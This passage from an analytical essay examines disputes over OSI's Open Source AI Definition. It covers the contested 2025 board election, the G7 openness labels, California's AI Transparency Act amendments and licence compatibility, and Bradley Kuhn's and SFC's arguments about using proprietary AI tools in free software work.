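Fontana answered that companies were already calling such models open source, regardless of the OSAID, and that he had not seen OSI criticise them publicly for it. He added that, before the OSAID, OSI had never said that an open source licence was all a model needed. Without a definition, he argued, such a model's status would be undecided, and OSI would not have approved it. He also found the OSAID unclear about how much of the training code a developer must publish. He conceded that the definition in theory put OSI in a stronger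 position to object to weights-only releases, but he would still have preferred OSI to wait for broad agreement before adopting one.

His answer is convincing against Llama but less so for a model like Muse Glimmer, which has an approved licence and no published training data. Under his approach, OSI could for years say only that it was undecided about such a model. He accepted that drawback because he believed the OSAID was not changing anyone's behaviour. His complaint about OSI's silence is also out of date, because by August 2025 OSI said it was pushing back against people who used "open source AI" to mean open weights alone.

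### Evidence of the definition's influence

Fontana said the OSAID had "zero impact" on what companies did or said. A participant from Japan disagreed, saying that nearly all the Japanese developers at their talks had understood the definition in outline, and that the Japanese government and companies such as Toyota knew of it. The participant's blog post explaining it had drawn 10,000 views. More importantly, the participant said, Japanese companies that released models under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence now rarely called them open source and simply named the licence.

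Page views and awareness are weak evidence of influence. The change in wording would be a real effect, and the one OSI wanted, but the evidence for it is one supporter's observation. If that observation is accurate, "zero impact" was an overstatement, and repeal might have encouraged those companies to start using the label again.

Accounts from universities differed. One participant reported that some faculty members, university open source offices and a consortium of research libraries had endorsed the OSAID or issued statements of support, and warned that these supporters would take repeal as a sign that their work on it had not mattered. Another academic, who had contributed to OSI's process, replied that the definition was "not all that useful or important to academia". Researchers need access to data more than they need an open licence, and a developer can meet the OSAID without sharing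 the data. A model whose licence restricts some uses can still be adequate for research.

Cassel reported that outside the forum, at least 20 organisations had endorsed OSI's definition, including Mozilla, Suse and the Eclipse Foundation. But the Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-endorsed body that sets a standard for freely shared technology, planned to keep requiring open training data, a stricter rule than OSI's. Endorsing a definition takes little effort, while the Alliance was deciding what its own standard would require.

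### The 2025 election

The election did not settle how much support repeal had, because OSI excluded Kuhn and Fontana before counting the votes. Polls closed on 17 March 2025, and an hour later OSI told candidates to sign its board agreement within 47 hours if they wanted the board to consider them. The agreement requires directors to "support publicly all Board decisions", a clause the reform platform had called a code of silence. Kuhn and Fontana struck it out and signed the rest. In Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025), OSI said it had excluded three candidates from the count, two because they had not signed the current agreement and one because the signed copy arrived late. Maffulli told Kuhn that the document he had signed was not the one the board had sent, according to Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*. Kuhn (2025), in *I Signed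 an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results*, objected that OSI had never before demanded this ahead of the results, and that its chair had told candidates at orientation that only the winners would need to sign. Piana and Ruth Suehle won the two affiliate seats, and McCoy Smith, who like Piana had defended the OSAID, won the individual seat. FOSS Force (2025) reported on a petition for the full results. OSI's published figures of 48 affiliate and 159 individual ballots do not show how many voters backed Kuhn or Fontana.

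### The OSAID in late 2026

OSI has not repealed the OSAID or recast it as recommendations, but it dropped the spring 2026 board election. OSI said in its *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026) that the votes, which had always been advisory, had caused confusion and reduced trust, and that it would continue "advancing" the OSAID. During his campaign, Kuhn had written in *Repeated Mistakes Lead to Unfair OSI Elections* (2025) that he would support ending the elections if OSI preferred to choose its own directors, because a vote the board could ignore gave people only the illusion of power.

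Few developers have met the definition. The industry analyst firm RedMonk called its adoption "minimal" in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026). It sorted 68 prominent models using four labels that the G7's digital ministers had approved in Paris on 29 May 2026. Twenty-eight were closed, 20 had published weights under restrictive licences, and 20 had published weights under OSI-approved licences. None qualified as open source AI. RedMonk left out Olmo and Pythia, another fully documented family, because they were not competitive with the models in the sample.

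OSI helped to draft the labels. G7 (2026) describes the meaning of "open source AI" as contested and treats openness as a spectrum, whereas Maffulli insisted in 2025 that a system is either open source or not.

| G7 label | What the developer releases | Licence | Likely example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, code for running and training the model, all training data | Open source | Olmo 3.1 |
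| Open Source AI | The same, but with a description of any data that is legally or technically impossible to share | Open source | A model trained partly on medical records |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code for running the model | Open source | Muse Glimmer |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code for running the model | Restricts use | Llama 4, Muse Spark Open |

The second label resembles the OSAID but allows fewer exceptions, as the Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledged. A developer may withhold data only when sharing it is impossible, not because the data is commercially valuable. Kuhn had predicted that the OSAID would be very hard to tighten once companies relied on it. But so few did that OSI could help write a stricter version without taking the label from any model in RedMonk's sample. The G7 document is non-binding, however, and OSI has kept its own definition.

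RedMonk expects "open weights" to become the usual term, and thinks this might be the best outcome. Companies could advertise a degree of openness without using a term that implies more, and "open source" would keep its meaning for software. Meta already does this with Muse Spark Open. RedMonk also questions the reasoning that Kuhn blamed for the OSAID's faults, suggesting that a definition too strict for anyone to use may not have been bad.

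OSI's licence approvals could still blur the distinction. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked OSI to approve OpenMDW-1.1, a licence written for AI models that already covers 19 of Nvidia's. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that the request had drawn more than 90 messages of debate and that approval was not certain. If OSI approves it, more models will join the many that have an OSI-approved licence but fail OSI's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used open models have an OSI-approved licence, and warns that this does not mean they meet the OSAID. OSI has also set up a fellowship to build consensus on what an AI system needs to be called open source. Kuhn and Fontana had wanted it to build that consensus before adopting a definition.

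## 2026: Kuhn on California's AI Transparency Act and the use of proprietary models

In the summer of 2026, a California bill on labelling AI-generated images raised the question of whether a model can have an open source licence if the model's maker must sometimes revoke it. Four companies said it could not, and Kuhn accused them of misrepresenting how free software licences work.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires developers of generative AI to embed a hidden, machine-readable label in the images, video and audio their systems produce. The label identifies the developer, the system and the time of creation. The original text, which appears in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, required a developer who learned that a licensee had removed the code that adds the label to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

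SB 1000, a bill by State Senator Josh Becker, amended the act. Its June draft cut the deadline to 72 hours and required developers' licences to state that the system must keep complying with the act and that the developer could end the licence of anyone who modified it so that it no longer complied. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) presented the changes as making the act compatible with "common licensing practices", and recorded no opposition as of 16 June.

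A week later GitHub announced that it had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for amendments. GitHub argued that open source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that developers can build on each other's code without fear of losing it, and that a duty to revoke them would undermine this. The coalition considered the duty unnecessary because the act already applies directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems. It proposed that the original developer only have to notify downstream users.

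On 3 July, Kuhn (2026) called this argument "sophistry" in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. He thought the law was good on balance and wanted its transparency rules to apply to every LLM-gen-AI system. SFC uses "LLM-gen-AI" as shorthand for generative AI systems built on a large language model, chiefly coding assistants.

### Whether the law affects any open source system

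Kuhn argued that the dispute was moot because no such system in wide use is "anywhere near FOSS". The part on the user's computer is proprietary and connects to trade-secret software on a company's server. He wrote that GitHub had not named any system whose distribution the law would prevent, because there isn't one.

This is a fair description of GitHub's Copilot, but the act requires labels only on images, video and audio, so it has little bearing on coding assistants. It matters far more for models that generate pictures or sound, and a member of the coalition publishes one under an open source licence. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* is an image model that runs on a consumer graphics card. Its weights are under Apache 2.0, and its page on Hugging Face showed about 229,000 downloads in a month. (The larger 9B version has a non-commercial licence, so it fails the OSD.)

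Kuhn could reply that FLUX is not FOSS either, since Black Forest Labs offers the weights and the code to run them but no training data. The missing data matters for the label "open source AI", but not for the coalition's objection. Apache 2.0 is irrevocable with or without the training data, so a developer would have the same problem if the law ordered it to terminate an Apache licence.

The argument fails even with the qualifier "in wide use". That qualifier fit the original act, which covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000 removed that threshold.

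Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) also wrote a letter for supporters to adapt and send to Becker. SFC's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000* claims instead that none of the companies releases any "end-to-end" generative AI system under an open source licence. SFC does not define "end-to-end", but if it means everything from training data to finished model, FLUX is no longer a counterexample.

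Hugging Face's *Parler TTS Mini v1*, a text-to-speech model, is probably a counterexample to the letter's claim. Hugging Face describes it as "fully open-source", with all the datasets, training code and weights public under a permissive licence. A complaint about a sister model, Parler-TTS Mini Expresso, is a reason for caution. In *Legal issue(s)*, a user called Martmists pointed out that Expresso had an Apache 2.0 label although its training data was under a licence that forbids commercial use. Unless Mini v1 has a similar fault, the letter's claim is wrong about a coalition member, and about a kind of output that the act covers. SFC's claim would have been easier to defend if it had covered only the companies' main commercial products.

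### Adding a term to an MIT licence

Kuhn agreed that the MIT and BSD licences are irrevocable, but pointed out that they let redistributors add terms. GitHub could therefore release all of Copilot under the MIT licence with one extra term that satisfied California's law.

He is right that the MIT licence permits adding terms, but it also permits a company to put the code in a proprietary product, so that permission does not show that the result is still open source. In the thread where Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) announced Kuhn's reply, a critic argued that no licence that complied with the draft could be open source, because the draft required developers to restrict how people may modify the system, and neither the four freedoms nor the OSD allows such a restriction. The critic also objected to the original act, arguing that someone who removed the label would not have breached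 the licence, since every open source licence permits changes to the code, and that a developer who terminated the licence anyway would be the one in breach.

The critic's argument is mostly right but a little too broad, because some open source licences do set conditions on modified versions. For example, Kuhn's Affero GPL, which OSI approves, requires anyone who modifies a program to offer the source to people who use it over a network. One could argue that requiring modified versions to keep the labelling code would protect the public in a similar way.

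Kuhn did not make this argument, and it would probably not have justified the draft. The Affero condition is meant to give more people the source and the freedoms that depend on it, whereas a label on an image gives nobody any freedom over the software. The draft also required compliance with a whole chapter of California law, which the legislature can amend at any time, and made no exception for licensees in other countries. OSI objected to Llama 2's licence in 2023 partly because it required users to obey the law. A model under "MIT plus California" would have a similar defect, and the G7's label for it would be "Weights Available AI".

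### The GPL's clauses on conflicting duties

Kuhn doubted that any of these companies would ever choose a copyleft licence, but argued that the GPL would still work if one did. Under section 12 of GPLv3, anyone who cannot satisfy both the licence and a conflicting legal obligation may not "convey" the work at all, meaning they may not pass copies to others. Kuhn explained that the clause exists mainly because of patents, whose owners can demand royalties that the GPL does not allow.

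Kuhn imagined a company that releases a model under the GPL, licenses it to others and then breaks California's labelling rules. Section 12 of the GPL would require the company and all its licensees to stop distributing the model. The GPL also terminates automatically when someone violates it, so a law calling for termination did not seem foreign to him. He thought SB 1000 had brought the act closer to copyleft by replacing "revoke" with "terminate", the word the GPL uses.

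This persuaded WITNESS (2026), a group that helps people record and verify video evidence. It endorsed SFC's analysis in a letter to Becker and asked him to keep the termination clause. The group argued that without the clause, a licensee could strip out the labels and carry on indefinitely.

Section 12, however, stops distribution when the GPL and the draft conflict, rather than making them compatible. If nobody may share a model, the coalition's fear has come true. The draft also required a licensee whose licence had ended to stop *using* the system, whereas section 12 restricts only distribution. Automatic termination doesn't help either, because someone can remove the labelling code without breaking any of the GPL's terms. Kuhn's claim about the whole distribution chain also seems too strong, since section 12 applies to a person who is under the conflicting obligation, and a recipient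 in Japan may have no duty under California law.

Kuhn wrote that if a court disagreed with his analysis, "a simple addition" to section 7 of GPLv3 would solve the problem. That section lets people who add material to a GPL program attach a few listed kinds of restriction, such as requiring others to preserve author attributions or forbidding them to misrepresent where the material came from. Those terms concern the program and its notices, while a label naming the developer, though similar, would apply to every picture someone makes with the program. GPLv3 treats any unlisted restriction as a "further restriction", which the recipient may remove, so a labelling term would probably have no force under section 7 as it stands.

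Kuhn may have meant changing section 7 itself, since he added that there was no need to rush to update the GPL. Changing it could work, but only the FSF can publish a new version, and it would first have to decide whether a free software licence should control what a program puts in its output.

### The law California passed

SB 1000 became law and took effect on 30 September 2026. By then the legislature had rewritten the clause that Kuhn analysed. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new rule as a process of notice, remediation and reporting. The final text, available from CalMatters (2026), differs from the earlier versions as follows.

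| | Original act | June 2026 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers with over 1 million monthly users | Any developer of a publicly accessible system | Any developer of a publicly accessible system |
| What licensees must receive | A contract requiring them to keep the labelling function | Licence terms requiring compliance and allowing termination | Notice of their duties under the act |
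| Developer's duty on learning of a breach | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Terminate within 72 hours | Terminate, or send a notice, within 72 hours |
| Licensee's duty | Stop using the system after revocation | Stop using or sharing it after termination | After a notice, fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and report back within 96 hours |

If a licensee does not report back, or reports having done neither, the developer must inform the state's Attorney General. As in the June draft, developers need to act only against licensees they can identify, and need not monitor anyone.

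The option of sending a notice removes most of the conflict. A developer who has published weights under Apache 2.0 can leave the licence unchanged and warn the licensee, whom the statute then requires to restore the labels or stop. A law can limit what people do with a program without making its licence less open source, because the OSD applies only to licences. The result is close to the coalition's proposal, although the coalition's letter may not have caused the change. Kuhn's conclusion that the law and FOSS licences can coexist is right about the final version, but because of the new notice option rather than the arguments he gave in July.

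Other parts of the law may trouble publishers of weights more. A hobbyist who publishes a small image model now has the same labelling duties as a large company, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation per day. The label must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but the whole duty applies only as far as is technically feasible. People who download weights control the code that runs them, so they can delete the example watermark that Black Forest Labs includes in FLUX's inference code, whereas images from the company's own online service carry signed metadata. The law is unclear about whether a removable watermark is enough when nothing better is feasible. If it is not, publishing the weights of an image model in California may be unlawful.

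From 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown (2025), sites that offer model weights or source code for download must also not knowingly provide a generative AI system that fails to place the required disclosures. Hugging Face and GitHub are both such sites, so they had reasons to worry about the act that were unrelated to irrevocable licences. SB 1000 extended this duty to many more models by removing the user threshold. Kuhn's reply covers only the licensing clause.

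### Why Kuhn accepts the use of proprietary models

A month before he dismissed the coalition's systems as nowhere near FOSS, Kuhn argued that free software developers may sometimes have a duty to use proprietary tools, a conclusion that surprised him. In *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Proprietary Software Usage*, published on 2 June, Kuhn (2026) asks when it is acceptable to use them to create or improve urgently needed copyleft software.

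Kuhn considers avoiding proprietary software a real duty, but a minor one compared with the duty not to write it. In his view, someone who writes a proprietary program harms everyone who ever uses it, whereas using one "harms only the self", provided the user does not encourage others to join in. He thinks it is better for a developer to use a proprietary tool if doing so will spare many people from needing such tools later. He lists three things that can justify using proprietary software: fulfilling a more important duty unrelated to software, reducing the number of people who use proprietary programs, and speeding up work on urgently needed free software.

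Most of his examples are mundane. He puts up with supermarkets' proprietary coupon websites because frugality is part of his moral code. SFC uses proprietary banking and donation systems so that volunteers in its member projects don't have to. In November 2025 he replaced an old laptop that ran entirely on free software with one whose firmware is 77.5 per cent proprietary, counted by packages. He estimates that the change made his work for SFC at least 50 per cent more efficient.

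The historical example is more persuasive. When Richard Stallman and others began the GNU system in the 1980s, they could have avoided proprietary software by writing everything from the lowest level up. Kuhn thinks this would have taken three to five people about a decade. Instead they wrote the Emacs editor on proprietary Unix systems in under a year, and used proprietary compilers to build GCC, their free compiler. For at least 15 years the whole community worked on systems that were partly proprietary.

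The essay does not mention AI, but on 18 June Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) applied the same reasoning to AI in its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, which Kuhn helped to draft with a committee. The recommendations begin by calling for support for people who reject the tools and condemning employers who require their use. Item 11 then says that where such systems, "including proprietary ones", can massively accelerate improvements to FOSS, using them is "an appropriate strategic compromise". Item 12 asks people with the right skills to make building "FOSS-friendlier" systems a high priority, but concedes that no system yet meets the ideal SFC described in 2024.

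Kuhn can therefore call a system proprietary and still accept its use without contradicting himself, because he treats these as separate questions. His approach depends on accurate labels, because a developer who believes a model is already free has no reason to see using it as a compromise or to want a replacement.

Many replies to Software Freedom Conservancy's announcement were hostile, and one disputed the argument's premise that use harms only the user. The commenter wrote that using a MacBook mostly harms its owner, but "using LLMs harms us all", through its effects on water supplies, workers, artists and the power of the very rich.

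Kuhn answered a similar objection in the thread by saying that people who use ordinary proprietary software also affect everyone around them, citing Facebook and document formats that are hard to edit without a proprietary program. His answer weakens the contrast with older software, but it also contradicts his essay. If using Facebook harms other people, proprietary software never harmed only its users, and he has to weigh the harm to others against the benefit to free software in each case. SFC does only part of this weighing in its recommendations, leaving environmental and other social harms to experts in those fields. The essay's condition about not encouraging others is also hard to reconcile with item 11, where SFC writes that developers "should feel comfortable" choosing these tools, though it adds that it is never comfortable recommending them.

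Another commenter argued that generative AI is meant to move the means of production from developers to the owners of models. Kuhn replied that copyright and proprietary software had the same aim, and that the movement had used its oppressors' tools to reach "a strong stalemate". Copyleft, for example, relies on copyright law to keep software free. The commenter doubted this, calling it an arms race in which only the other side has funding.

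Kuhn's comparison with copyright has another weakness. Anyone who writes a program can use copyright law without asking a software company, but the owner of a hosted model can raise its price, change it or withdraw it. GNU is a better precedent, but GCC's developers no longer needed the proprietary compilers once GCC could compile itself. A programmer who writes free software with a proprietary model still depends on the model. The closest equivalent to GCC would be a free model built with a proprietary one's help, and some companies forbid this, as Meta did in Llama 2's licence. Item 11 includes a warning to study the terms of any proprietary licence very carefully.

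The compromise in item 11 will therefore be temporary only if people succeed at item 12. SFC says there are "obvious avenues" for progress but does not name any. Its recommendations do not discuss published weights, which could reduce dependence on proprietary models in the meantime. A company cannot withdraw a copy of an Apache-licensed model that is already on someone's computer, even if it never publishes the training data.
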